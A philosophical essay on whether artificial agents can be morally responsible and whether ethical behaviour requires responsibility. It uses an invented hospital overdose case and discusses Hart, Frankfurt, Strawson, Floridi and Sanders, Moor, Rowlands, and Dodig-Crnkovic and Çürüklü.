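# Moral responsibility and ethical behaviour in artificial agents

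## What does it mean for an agent to be morally responsible?

Moral responsibility is a relation between an agent and something the agent has done or failed to do that opens the agent to praise or blame. Philosophers have studied it mostly in adult human beings, and usually alongside free will. Researchers have more recently asked whether artificial agents can also be morally responsible. These agents are robots or programs that take in information and act on their surroundings without step-by-step human direction. In 2012 Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic and Baran Çürüklü called moral responsibility "one of the essential characteristics of ethical behaviour" and argued that robots and software agents can hold a limited, functional form of it. A claim that an agent is responsible can be plainly true in one sense of the word and false or contested in another.

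An invented case helps to distinguish the senses of responsibility. A hospital uses an artificial agent that reads each prescription, works out the dose and delivers it through a bedside pump. A pharmacist watches the doses on a screen as they go out and can stop any of them. A doctor correctly prescribes 5 milligrams of a sedative, but the agent delivers 50, and the patient stops breathing and suffers lasting harm. A company built the agent, and the hospital bought it, connected it to the pumps and decided how many pumps one pharmacist should watch.

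### Five senses of responsibility

Most lists of the senses of "responsibility" go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish four: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. A chapter in *Hart on Responsibility* discusses his scheme. For the overdose, a slightly different set of five is useful.

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought that outcome about, which does not imply fault. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, gives the example of the weather conditions responsible for a humid summer. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest testing whether something is a cause by asking whether it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. The dispensing agent easily passes this test. The hospital's decision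 to connect it to the pumps does too, since the wrong figure would have hurt nobody without a pump to act on it. The pharmacist's failure to press stop probably also passes.

Real accidents also tend to have many causes. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability all played a part, and Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. NHS England has advised incident investigators against using the word "cause", because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated. On their account, causing a harm is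 necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either.

Task responsibility comes with a role: someone assigns a job and expects the holder to see it done. The agent's task is to deliver the prescribed dose, and the pharmacist's is to catch errors. Some manager presumably has the task of checking that one pharmacist can do this for a whole ward. Tasks can be badly assigned. Porter and colleagues want them to be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties; they point out that nobody can take over an automated car instantaneously. If doses scroll past faster than anyone can read them, the pharmacist's failure to catch an error is weak evidence against her. Porter and colleagues also hold that an AI system can have tasks but no duties. It has no legal duties because it is not a legal person, and no moral duties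 because, in their view, it cannot choose not to act as it does and so is not a moral agent. The claim about moral duties is still disputed, but hardly anyone would deny that the machine has a task.

Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. In a common-law country, the patient would probably sue for negligence. She would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. She could sue the pharmacist or the hospital, which can be liable both for its own decisions and, as an employer, for the wrongs of its staff. The company may face a claim for a defective product. The agent is not a possible defendant because, according to Porter and colleagues, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. They worry that the clinician nearest to the harm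 is the easiest person to sue, and so becomes a "liability sink" who absorbs claims that belong with others further up the chain.

Courts can also convict people who have done nothing blameworthy. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, cites a 1964 British statute under which someone who reasonably believed he was carrying baking powder was guilty of possession if the powder was in fact a scheduled drug. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust, but they were legally valid, so a court's finding of liability does not settle who deserves blame.

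An agent is accountable when others can call on it to explain its conduct and to bear the consequences. Duff separates these two demands with the example of a driver who hits a parked car. The driver owes the owner an explanation even before anyone knows whether he was at fault. He may have a justification (he swerved to avoid a small boy) or an excuse (the steering failed, although he had maintained the car conscientiously). Both avert blame while admitting that he did the damage. Or he may deny having acted at all, because an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious. The owner can also believe his explanation and still blame him, for example if he swerved to avoid a snail.

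Duff adds that in ordinary moral life people owe this kind of answer even for faultless accidents. The pharmacist, the hospital and the company therefore all owe the patient an explanation, and owing one is not yet a mark of guilt. The dispensing agent may keep a log and even print a reason for each dose. Whether that amounts to answering for the dose, or only helps people to answer for it, is much harder to say. (Usage varies here: Porter and colleagues apply "accountability" to agents who deserve resentment, which is closer to blameworthiness.)

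Blameworthiness, the most demanding of the five, means deserving blame for what one did. A person can be a cause of the overdose, have had the job of preventing it, and owe both damages and an explanation, yet still not deserve blame.

### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists hold that an agent is blameworthy for an act only if it has the right sort of control over the act and knows certain things about it, such as what the act is. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds the same two conditions at the core of Hart's work and traces them back at least to Aristotle.

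Duff uses the example of a broken vase to show how control and knowledge can each be missing. A guest walking down a hall knocks over his host's Ming vase. In one version, a child runs into him so violently that he stumbles into the vase, and he has no control over the collision. In the other, he opens a door in the ordinary way and hits the vase, which someone has just put behind it. He controls what he does but could not have known that it would break the vase. In both versions he is partly the cause of the breakage but is not to blame for it.

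The pharmacist may have had no chance to stop the pump, because it emptied before her screen refreshed. Her screen may instead have shown 5 milligrams while the pump delivered 50. Or it may have shown 50 in red, with a working stop button, while she was reading a magazine. In that last case she also did not know about the dose, but few people would excuse her, because she should have known.

Philosophers disagree about what the knowledge condition for moral responsibility requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, causing Mary to fall off it and break her arm. To deserve blame, John might have to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to him. Each of these requirements is disputed.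 For example, some philosophers think John must believe that Mary might break her arm, while others think he need only believe that someone might get hurt.

An agent may not need knowledge to be morally responsible, because true belief seems to be enough in its place. In a case from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, a man named Dorfman wants to poison his wife and buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the powder is genuine, and she dies. Dorfman believed it was arsenic but did not know it, since he had no good reason to trust the seller, and he is no less blameworthy for that.

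Ignorance is usually no excuse when it is the agent's own fault. Suppose John mistook the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the booklet that explained it. His blame for what happened to Mary's arm then derives from his blame for throwing away the booklet. But if he is to blame for that only if he was aware of what he was doing and what it might lead to, his blame must ultimately be traced to an act he knew was wrong, and often there may be no such act. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman and others accept this and conclude that people deserve blame less often than common sense suggests.

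Their opponents reply that the requirement is too strict. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems blameworthy even though he wasn't thinking about the allergy, so perhaps dormant knowledge is enough. Some go further and drop the knowledge condition, or treat it as superfluous once the control condition is met. Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, argues against both views.

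Philosophers dispute whether an agent controls an act only if he could have done otherwise, which is a natural reading of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* presents Harry Frankfurt's 1969 counterexample, in which a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is ready to tamper with Jones's deliberation if Jones wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own.

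Critics ask how Black can be sure what Jones will do. If earlier events already determined the choice, then anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If earlier events did not determine it, Jones may have had an alternative after all. Later writers have revised the case to avoid this dilemma, but the argument continues. The case has had a lasting effect in shifting attention from the options an agent had to the process that actually produced the act, and whether the agent's own reasons were part of that process.

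A failure of control or knowledge on one occasion is an excuse. It does not change the agent's general standing, so colleagues of the pharmacist with the faulty screen can still demand care from her tomorrow. Philosophers distinguish excuses from exemptions. A toddler who wanders onto the ward and pulls out a line is exempt and needs no excuse, since nobody can reasonably demand better of a toddler. For the dispensing agent, the question of exemption comes first, because an excuse makes sense only for an agent who could in principle be to blame. If the agent is exempt and every person involved has a good excuse, the overdose is an example of what writers on AI call a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to be responsible although no person or machine meets the conditions.

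### Being responsible and holding responsible

Suppose the hospital suspends the pharmacist with the faulty screen. It holds her responsible, although she is not responsible in the sense of deserving blame. Porter and colleagues describe this kind of pattern as a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a wider failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Conversely, a manager who doubled the number of pumps per pharmacist, knowing the risk, may deserve blame but never receive any.

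Even when nobody has the facts wrong, an act can belong to someone without it being clear that he should be fully blamed for it. The philosopher Gary Watson considers a vicious criminal who was abused as a child. The man's cruelty is his own and expresses what he stands for, yet many people hesitate to blame him fully. Watson takes this hesitation to be about fairness, and he distinguishes whether an act belongs to someone from whether it is fair to make him suffer for it.

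In a 1962 paper, P. F. Strawson located responsibility in the practice of responding to one another with reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. On one reading, being responsible just is having a place in that practice, rather than a prior fact that explains why people hold one another responsible. The standard objection is that a community could then never be wrong about whom it blames. According to Tognazzini, most contemporary philosophers therefore hold that to be responsible is to be an *appropriate* target of those attitudes, and that facts about the agent determine what is appropriate. Zimmerman's "ledger" view leaves the attitudes out of the definition altogether and holds that an agent has moral credits and debits whether or not anyone responds.

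If the practice comes first, a community might make a new kind of agent responsible by coming to treat it as responsible. On the ledger view, the community could be mistaken in doing so.

### Looking back and looking forward

Investigators of the overdose can ask what the people involved deserve for what they did, or which response would make another overdose less likely. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility is about the first, backward-looking question or the second, forward-looking one.

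Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, took an entirely forward-looking view. He thought that to ask who is responsible is to ask whom to punish or reward so that punishment and reward achieve their goal, and that the idea of punishment as retaliation for past wrong had no place in a cultivated society. J. J. C. Smart held a similar view in 1961, that to call someone responsible for an act is to assume he would have refrained if given a motive to. R. Jay Wallace objects that this leaves out the attitude in blame, which is directed at the particular person who did wrong. A forward-looking approach considers anyone the response might influence. In an exceptional case it might even recommend treating an innocent person as blameworthy, for instance by making an example of the blameless pharmacist so that her colleagues watch their screens more closely.

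That is a serious objection to Schlick and Smart, and more recent versions of their view are designed to avoid it. Manuel Vargas justifies the system of praise and blame as a whole, rather than each act of blaming, by its tendency to develop the capacities that moral agency requires. Derk Pereboom denies that anyone deserves blame but keeps some blaming practices to protect potential victims, repair relationships and form character.

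"Forward-looking" has a second use that is easily confused with the first. The pharmacist on tomorrow's shift has responsibilities in the sense of duties she has yet to carry out, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls prospective responsibility. Schlick's thesis concerns what justifies praise and blame for things already done. Someone can accept that people have prospective duties and still think that blame for past actions is purely a matter of desert.

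### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is an agent whose own conduct can be right or wrong. This definition leaves open whether every moral agent must also be responsible for its conduct, because that is disputed. A moral patient, such as a sedated person, is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself.

Most adults are both moral agents and moral patients. An infant is a moral patient, because it can be wronged, but it is not a moral agent. Many people would say the same of dogs. It is harder to find a moral agent that is not a moral patient. Companies perhaps come closest. Porter and colleagues report that most philosophers count institutions as moral agents, and it is at least doubtful that anyone can wrong a company itself, as distinct from the people in it.

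A being can be a moral agent without being a moral patient, or the reverse, because the two depend on different features. Agency requires abilities such as grasping a reason and acting on it, whereas being a patient depends on what can happen to a being. On the view that Jeremy Bentham made famous, the capacity to suffer is what counts. Kant's followers have tied agency and patiency more closely by treating morality as something that holds among rational agents, but that is a substantive theory and needs its own defence.

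So even if the dispensing agent feels nothing and switching it off wrongs nobody, it might still be responsible for the overdose. If it did act wrongly, that alone would not mean the hospital owes it anything.

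## Can behaviour be ethical if the agent is not responsible for it?

"Ethical behaviour" usually means morally good behaviour, such as telling a patient the truth. It can also mean any behaviour that is open to moral judgement, whether good or bad. In this wider sense, lying to the patient is also ethical behaviour, because it makes sense to ask whether the lie was wrong, whereas it makes no sense to ask that about a sneeze or a thunderstorm.

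Responsibility cannot be what makes behaviour morally good, because responsible agents often do wrong. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) points out in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that an agent can be accountable for violating a norm only if it failed to conform to it. So responsibility could at most define ethical behaviour in the wide sense. It might still be necessary for good behaviour, since nothing can be morally good unless it is open to moral judgement. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü's phrase "one of the essential characteristics" also requires only that responsibility be necessary.

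### The argument from moral reasons

The case for making responsibility central runs as follows.

1. Ethical conduct is more than conformity to a rule, because something can conform by luck, or for reasons unrelated to morality.
2. Conduct is ethical only if it is the agent's own act and the agent does it for moral reasons.
3. An agent that acts in this way is answerable for what it does, and being answerable for one's acts is what moral responsibility is.
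4. Therefore only a responsible agent can behave ethically.

The classic illustration of step 1 comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone, even children, the same fair price, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant holds that the shopkeeper's conduct conforms to duty but has no moral worth, because he does not act from duty. People likewise don't call a vending machine honest for charging children and adults the same price.

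An honest trader differs from both in his relation to his act. Fleig-Goldstein mentions three philosophical accounts of this relation. Donald Davidson requires that the act come from the agent's own intentional states, such as beliefs and desires. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that it come from a process that responds to reasons, and Christine Korsgaard requires that it be grounded in the agent's commitments. On any of these accounts, a trader who charges a fair price because it is fair has an answer when a customer asks him why, which makes step 3 seem natural.

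But the shopkeeper example also reveals a problem with the argument. He does not set his prices for moral reasons, yet he is fully responsible for them, and he would deserve blame if he shortchanged the child. Thieves and liars rarely act for moral reasons either. So step 2, as it stands, describes only admirable conduct, although the conclusion is meant to cover everything open to moral judgement.

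A defender can repair step 2 by requiring only that the agent be *able* to act for moral reasons, whether or not it does so this time. The shopkeeper passes this test because he could have cared about fairness, while the vending machine fails it. An agent then needs this ability to be responsible, but must use it to earn moral credit.

### Commitment and mere conformance

Fleig-Goldstein develops the contrast between the trader and the vending machine into a theory of when an AI system could be accountable. The theory centres on normative commitment, which is more than a tendency to behave in a certain way. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein counts someone as committed to a norm only if she is prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short, and to try to do better. A person can be committed to helping those in need even if she does too little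 for them.

A commitment is also not a tendency to acquire a tendency. Someone may be prone to becoming a compulsive social media user without thinking she ought to be one.

Crossing commitment with compliance gives four cases:

| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a commitment to it** | Moral agent, praiseworthy | Accountable, and blameworthy unless there is an excuse |
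| **Has no commitment to it** | Mere conformance, not praiseworthy | Incompetent system, not accountable |

According to Fleig-Goldstein, AI engineers currently aim for compliance. He cites Raphaël Millière's criticism that general training methods produce only "shallow alignment", in which a model learns to refuse certain requests and repeat safety phrases but cannot reason about what to do when its norms conflict. Attackers can exploit such conflicts, for example by setting honesty against harmlessness.

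It is difficult to tell from the outside whether a system has a commitment. One could look inside the system for beliefs about what ought to be done, but Fleig-Goldstein expects this to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a language model takes a sentence to be true, but these probes fail on changes as simple as negating the sentence.

The paper therefore proposes a behavioural criterion called meta-reflection. A system has this capacity toward a goal if, when its limits change, it changes its strategy in the right way and so keeps performing as well as those limits allow. Fleig-Goldstein argues that meta-reflection is both necessary and sufficient for a commitment, and that the limits at which performance breaks down are a measure of the commitment's strength. A memory test similarly shows that a person can retain a certain amount,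 even though the test doesn't locate the memories in her brain.

Suppose technicians halve the dispensing agent's computing time for each prescription. If it runs its usual checks in the usual order until time runs out, it has merely been conforming. If it switches to a faster procedure that still catches the most dangerous errors, this is some evidence that it is committed to safe dosing.

Kant's shopkeeper raises two difficulties for this account. Suppose he has no commitment to honesty and one day cheats the child. The table would class him as an incompetent system, though most people would blame him. The paper offers the table only as a "first gloss", and the natural correction, which the repaired step 2 uses, is to consider whether an agent is capable of the commitment.

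The other difficulty is with the criterion itself. A test that varies only a system's internal limits might show that the system robustly pursues something without showing that its reasons are moral. A shopkeeper devoted to profit would start writing down his prices if he became forgetful, and so would an honest one. As long as honesty is profitable, both will adapt equally well, so telling them apart would require a situation in which honesty would lose them money.

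### Responsibility by definition

Some philosophers build responsibility into the definition of a moral agent. Kenneth Einar Himma holds that the concept of moral agency is tied to accountability for one's behaviour, and regards this as comparatively uncontroversial. Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby likewise take a moral agent to be one that others can appropriately hold responsible for its actions and their consequences. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, also use "moral agency" to mean the ability to hold responsibility for one's actions.

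On the general view that Himma describes, moral agency takes two capacities. The agent must be able to choose its acts freely, which someone cannot do if another person has injected him with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. The agent must also know right from wrong. That involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as the one against harming people who have done no wrong, noticing which facts bring a principle into play, and applying it correctly in clear cases. (Himma suspects that all of this presupposes consciousness, which is a separate dispute.)

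Himma uses moral standards to link these capacities to accountability. If moral standards govern an agent's behaviour, they should guide that behaviour, and others should evaluate it by them. Himma concludes that the agent is accountable under those standards. But evaluation alone does not make an agent accountable, since an inspector can evaluate a bathroom scale for accuracy without holding the scale accountable for its errors.

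Himma's argument depends mainly on guidance, since only something that can understand a standard can be guided by it in the relevant way. Anyone who thinks evaluation is enough for ethics will therefore reject the definition.

### Good and evil without responsibility

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that behaviour can be ethical even if the agent is not responsible for it. They defend a "mind-less morality", in which an agent can be a source of moral good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility.

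Traditional moral thought distinguishes moral evil, which people produce, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and floods. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders argued that autonomous programs produce a hybrid kind of evil that fits neither class.

The 2004 argument starts from the observation that any description of a system selects some of its features and leaves out the rest. A buyer looks at a car's ownership history, a mechanic at its engine, and an insurer at its market value. Floridi and Sanders call such a selection of observable features a "level of abstraction". At a given level, they count something as an agent if it meets three criteria:

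- **Interactivity:** it responds to its surroundings by changing state, and acts on them in turn.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change state without a stimulus from outside.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which it changes state, so that from the outside it appears to learn.

A rock watched for half a minute meets none of these criteria. A pendulum is autonomous in this weak sense, but it is not interactive or adaptable.

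Whether something is an agent can depend on the level of abstraction at which it is described. One example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes. Each of its 304 boxes represents a board position and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random. After each game, he removes the beads he drew if Menace lost, doubles their number if it tied, and quadruples it if Menace won. After enough games, Menace no longer loses.

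Someone who watches Menace play a tournament sees its play improve, which a single game would not show. At that level, Menace meets all three criteria for being an agent. But anyone who opens the boxes finds a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace does not adapt, so it is not an agent.

Floridi and Sanders move from agents to moral agents by adding a threshold defined on the observable features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For the dispensing agent, the threshold might be that no dose exceeds the prescribed amount by more than a tenth. Suppose the agent adjusts its calculations overnight based on earlier patients' reactions, so that it appears to learn when observed from the ward. It then meets the three criteria, and delivering 50 milligrams instead of 5 makes it a morally evil agent in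 their sense.

"Evil" here implies no blame. Floridi and Sanders regard such an agent as accountable for the harm because it is the source, but not responsible for it because it had no intentions and made no free choice. This kind of accountability requires less than that of a driver who must explain to the owner of a parked car why he hit it, since the dispensing agent need not be able to explain anything.

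Their account contradicts step 1 of the argument for centrality. If being morally good consists in staying within a threshold, conformity is enough, and Kant's shopkeeper is as good as the honest trader. The requirement of moral reasons in step 2 then has no purpose. But someone who sees a moral difference between the two can reply that the threshold leaves out something that matters. Floridi and Sanders present mindless morality as a complement to the traditional approach, which suggests that they don't expect it to capture everything.

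Floridi has since taken the separation of agency from mind further, arguing in a 2025 article, *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, that AI is a new form of agency that does not require intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, similarly describes AI systems as solving problems and having significant consequences without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

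If Floridi is right about this, AI systems do not act for moral reasons, whereas the honest trader does because he understands why his price is fair. AI systems would therefore fail step 2, though they would still be agents in Floridi's sense. This does not settle who should be held responsible for what they do.

### Has "moral agent" changed its meaning?

Critics reply that Floridi and Sanders have redefined "moral agent", and so have not shown that moral agents in the ordinary sense can lack responsibility. In *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) argue that the three criteria widen the class of moral agents by weakening the concept. They say that a system that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients may have serious moral consequences without understanding anything about justice or harm. They distinguish behaviour, which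 has causes, from action, which comes from mental states and can also be explained by the agent's reasons. In their view, artificial agents play a moral role, but this does not make them moral agents in the strict sense.

Another objection is that moral agency should not depend on the observer's level of abstraction. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a similar point by comparing the user's view of a program with the designer's. According to the paper, if a table that the program cannot modify controls everything it does, the program is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour, even if the user cannot see the table.

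Floridi holds that the choice between levels of abstraction is not arbitrary, because people can rank them by how well they serve a given purpose. This helps, but it may not favour his conclusion. Investigators of the overdose want to know why the dose was wrong and how to prevent another, and the engineers' level of abstraction is usually better for that than the one used on the ward. On his own account of Menace, a learning program can stop being an agent once someone looks inside it. Floridi could answer that engineers often learn little about what a large learned model will do next from reading its code and parameters, so the view from outside remains useful even to experts.

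The criteria also seem too broad. An immune system exchanges signals with its surroundings, changes state without prompting, and learns from past infections. It can kill a patient by attacking a transplanted kidney, but few people would say that it had behaved unethically. Floridi and Sanders could accept that the immune system is an evil agent in their technical sense. Their criteria would then be useful for classifying sources of harm, but it would be less clear why the classification concerns ethics in particular.

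Brey (2014) instead calls the parts of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", which allows investigators to study an artifact's contribution to good and bad outcomes without calling it a moral agent. The moral factors in the overdose include the dispensing agent, the screen on which the pharmacist watches the doses, and the hospital's rule about how many pumps one pharmacist should watch.

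Part of this dispute is about words. Moral agency requires responsibility if a moral agent is defined as a responsible one, but not if it is defined as any adaptive source of good or evil. Neither definition shows whether the honest trader differs in a morally important way from an adaptive machine with fair prices. The argument from moral reasons is at least an attempt to identify such a difference.

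The choice of words can also have practical effects. Schmitz and Bryson warn of "ethics sinks", arrangements that let responsibility dissipate when organisations adopt AI systems with disputed moral status. They argue that these sinks result from design decisions, so organisations can avoid them. They call AI systems "ordinary" agents, which are active but have no moral status, and want every line of accountability to end with people. If a hospital instead recorded the dispensing agent as the accountable party, in Floridi and Sanders's thin sense of the word, the patient might reasonably suspect that nobody would answer her.

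### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent rather than giving a single definition (Misselhorn 2022, *Artificial Moral Agents*).

An *ethical impact agent* has good or bad effects that nobody need have built into it as a moral matter. Her example is a digital watch that helps its owner to keep appointments. An *implicit ethical agent* has moral values built into its construction. Cockpit alarms that warn of a collision belong here, as do cash machines that always pay out the right amount. (There are implicitly unethical machines too, such as slot machines designed to keep people playing for as long as possible.)

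An *explicit ethical agent* can recognise morally relevant information and use it to reach a decision, much as a chess program represents the board and works out a move. Only human beings so far qualify as *full ethical agents*, which also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about things) and free will.

A dispensing agent with a hard limit on every sedative dose would be an implicit ethical agent. It would be an explicit one if it represented the patient's pain, the risk to her breathing and her stated wish to stay awake, and weighed them against one another before choosing a dose.

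Misselhorn doubts whether watches and cash machines are agents, since their moral qualities come entirely from their use or their design. They are also weak counterexamples to the argument for centrality, which is about conduct. When people call a watch's effects good, they are judging an outcome, as they might when they call the weather good.

Explicit ethical agents are a more serious test because moral considerations enter into how they choose, and they can respond sensibly to situations nobody foresaw. Misselhorn places them between Kant's shopkeeper, whose self-interest happens to coincide with duty, and a person who acts from duty. They have no will, and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law. If weighing considerations in this way counts as acting for moral reasons, an explicit agent meets step 2. Since few people would hold it responsible, it would then be a counterexample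 to step 3.

Whether it counts depends on what a reason for acting is. On the standard theory, which goes back to David Hume, a reason combines a belief with a "pro-attitude" such as a desire. For example, someone goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes the library has a copy. Many philosophers deny that artificial systems have beliefs and desires.

Daniel Dennett's approach is more permissive. It allows an observer to attribute beliefs and desires to anything, such as a chess computer that "wants" to win, if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. On that view the dispensing agent can easily have moral reasons, but the defender of step 3 will probably say that reasons attributed so easily are not enough to make anyone answerable. Moor's scheme does not settle which view is right. He recommends that engineers aim for explicit ethical agents because they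 are interesting and within reach, and leaves open whether machines could ever be full ethical agents.

The scheme also oversimplifies by putting the four kinds in a single order. According to Misselhorn, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use two separate scales, one for autonomy and one for sensitivity to ethical considerations. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but little or no ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, has the reverse. So making a machine more autonomous does not by itself bring it closer to acting for moral reasons.

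### Animals that act for moral reasons

Witnesses on a busy highway in Chile saw a dog weave through traffic to reach another dog that a car had hit and drag it to the side of the road. If the rescuer acted out of concern for the injured dog, it seems to have done something good for a good reason, although hardly anyone would think it morally responsible.

Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that an animal can behave ethically without being responsible for what it does. He calls some animals "moral subjects", meaning that moral considerations sometimes motivate them. They can be motivated this way without thinking about morality, because an emotion such as compassion is already directed at another creature's suffering as something bad. Rowlands thinks an animal that acts on such an emotion acts for a moral reason, provided the emotion reliably responds to what is good or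 bad in the situation. He does not conclude that the animal is responsible, because it cannot ask whether it should act on its compassion.

Floridi and Sanders also count animals as moral agents, but they set aside the question of what animals feel, whereas Rowlands bases his argument on animals' feelings. He can therefore accept that ethical conduct requires more than conformity and must come from the agent's own moral reasons. He disputes step 3, which says that an agent acting for such reasons is answerable for its acts.

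One objection is that animals may not have these motives. Under Morgan's Canon, a rule of method in animal psychology, researchers should not explain behaviour by a sophisticated mental process if a simpler one can explain it. A dog that looks guilty beside a chewed newspaper may only have learned that chewed newspapers lead to scolding. Something equally simple might explain the rescue in Chile, and a few anecdotes cannot rule it out.

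But Rowlands's point can also be made with a young child. A two-year-old who gives her toy to her crying brother because he is sad has done something kind, and for the right reason. She is also too young to hold responsible.

A deeper objection comes from the tradition of Kant and Korsgaard, who connect acting for reasons with the capacity to examine them. Korsgaard describes this as the capacity to assess the possible grounds of one's actions and ask whether they are good reasons. According to the objection, a creature without this capacity is at the mercy of its motives. Compassion may cause it to help, but it does not treat the other's suffering as a reason to help.

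Rowlands replies that reflection cannot supply the missing control. If a creature can be at the mercy of its first-order motives, a person can equally be at the mercy of her thoughts about her motives, and further reflection only moves the problem up a level. This reply is effective against the claim that reflection gives an agent complete control, but less so against the modest claim that an agent who can sometimes notice and resist a bad motive has more control than one who cannot, and that answerability begins somewhere along that scale. Even if the modest claim is right, the two-year-old acted kindly before she could answer for anything.

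The complaint about changed meanings does not apply to Rowlands, who reserves the term "moral agent" for those who are responsible. A defender of step 3 has to say instead that the child's act was good but not open to moral judgement in the relevant sense, because nobody can properly judge *her* for it. The defender then gives up the claim that behaviour can be morally good only if the agent is responsible, and also makes the wide sense of "ethical behaviour" depend on judging agents for their acts, which is already very close to holding them responsible.

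These arguments give little support for calling the dispensing agent's behaviour ethical. Rowlands's animals and the two-year-old act for moral reasons because they care about someone else's suffering, and the pump's calculation of a dose involves no such concern.

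## What did Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü claim in 2012?

In *Robots: Ethical by Design*, Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü (2012) claimed that ethical robots are both possible and desirable. They worked at Mälardalen University in Sweden, where their group had built a robot that takes spoken commands and answers aloud. Industrial robots of the time stood behind fences because it was dangerous to go near them, but the two researchers expected robots to move into homes and public spaces within a few decades.

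Much of the paper surveys other people's arguments, and many of its steps are only a sentence or two long. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü present it as a contribution to requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a system must do before anyone builds it. This is probably why they spend less time on what responsibility is than on what engineers and organisations can achieve by assigning it.

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü think that only very simple agents do just what programmers have told them to do, although this is commonly believed of intelligent machines in general. Once a machine learns from experience, they argue, its engineers can no longer foresee everything it will do, and so should build some ethical capacity into it. They think the important comparison is between a machine with this capacity and an otherwise equivalent machine without it. That comparison makes a strong case for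 ethical design, since hardly anyone would prefer a dispensing agent that cannot notice a dangerous dose. But a hospital could want the better machine without thinking that the machine is responsible for anything.

### The sentence about responsibility

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü write that "one of the essential characteristics of ethical behaviour is moral responsibility", but they don't argue for this. Their next sentence introduces two approaches to responsibility: the "classical" approach, on which artifacts cannot have any, and the "pragmatic" approach, on which some artifacts can have it in various degrees. A little earlier, they write that agents with morally significant behaviour *should* have moral responsibility, and that in a robot this may only be a limited, functional kind. That is a requirement for designers, and it doesn't explain why ethical behaviour would involve responsibility.

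Still, their plan to build ethical robots depends on the sentence. If robots ought to behave ethically, and ethical behaviour involves responsibility, then robots need some form of responsibility. On the classical approach they cannot have any, so the plan fails. The pragmatic approach avoids this problem by offering a kind of responsibility that a machine can have.

Another way to rescue the 2012 paper would be to drop its claim about responsibility, since its practical programme does not depend on that claim. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, discuss a proposal by the machine ethics researchers Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who hold that a machine can do the morally correct thing, and justify it by citing an acceptable ethical principle, without being responsible for it. Engineers who accept this can build the same safeguards into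 the same robots and leave all the responsibility with people.

### Replies to the classical approach

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü quote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to state the classical approach, in which a responsible person is accountable for her morally significant conduct and is therefore a fitting target of praise or blame and of reward or punishment. They add that people usually hold an agent responsible only if it caused the outcome and was in the right mental state, above all intending what it did.

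The passage they quote also describes a responsible person as "not merely" able to do right or wrong, but accountable "beyond this". That seems to allow for someone who can do wrong without being accountable for it, which is hard to reconcile with their own sentence about essential characteristics.

Behdadi and Munthe describe a similar position, which they call the standard view of moral agency, and name the philosopher Deborah Johnson as one of its main proponents in the debate about machines. Johnson requires that the agent's own mental states, such as beliefs and desires, form a reason for acting and directly cause what its body does. By this test, the dispensing agent that delivered 50 milligrams did not act at all, because what caused the dose was something inside it that was not a reason of its own.

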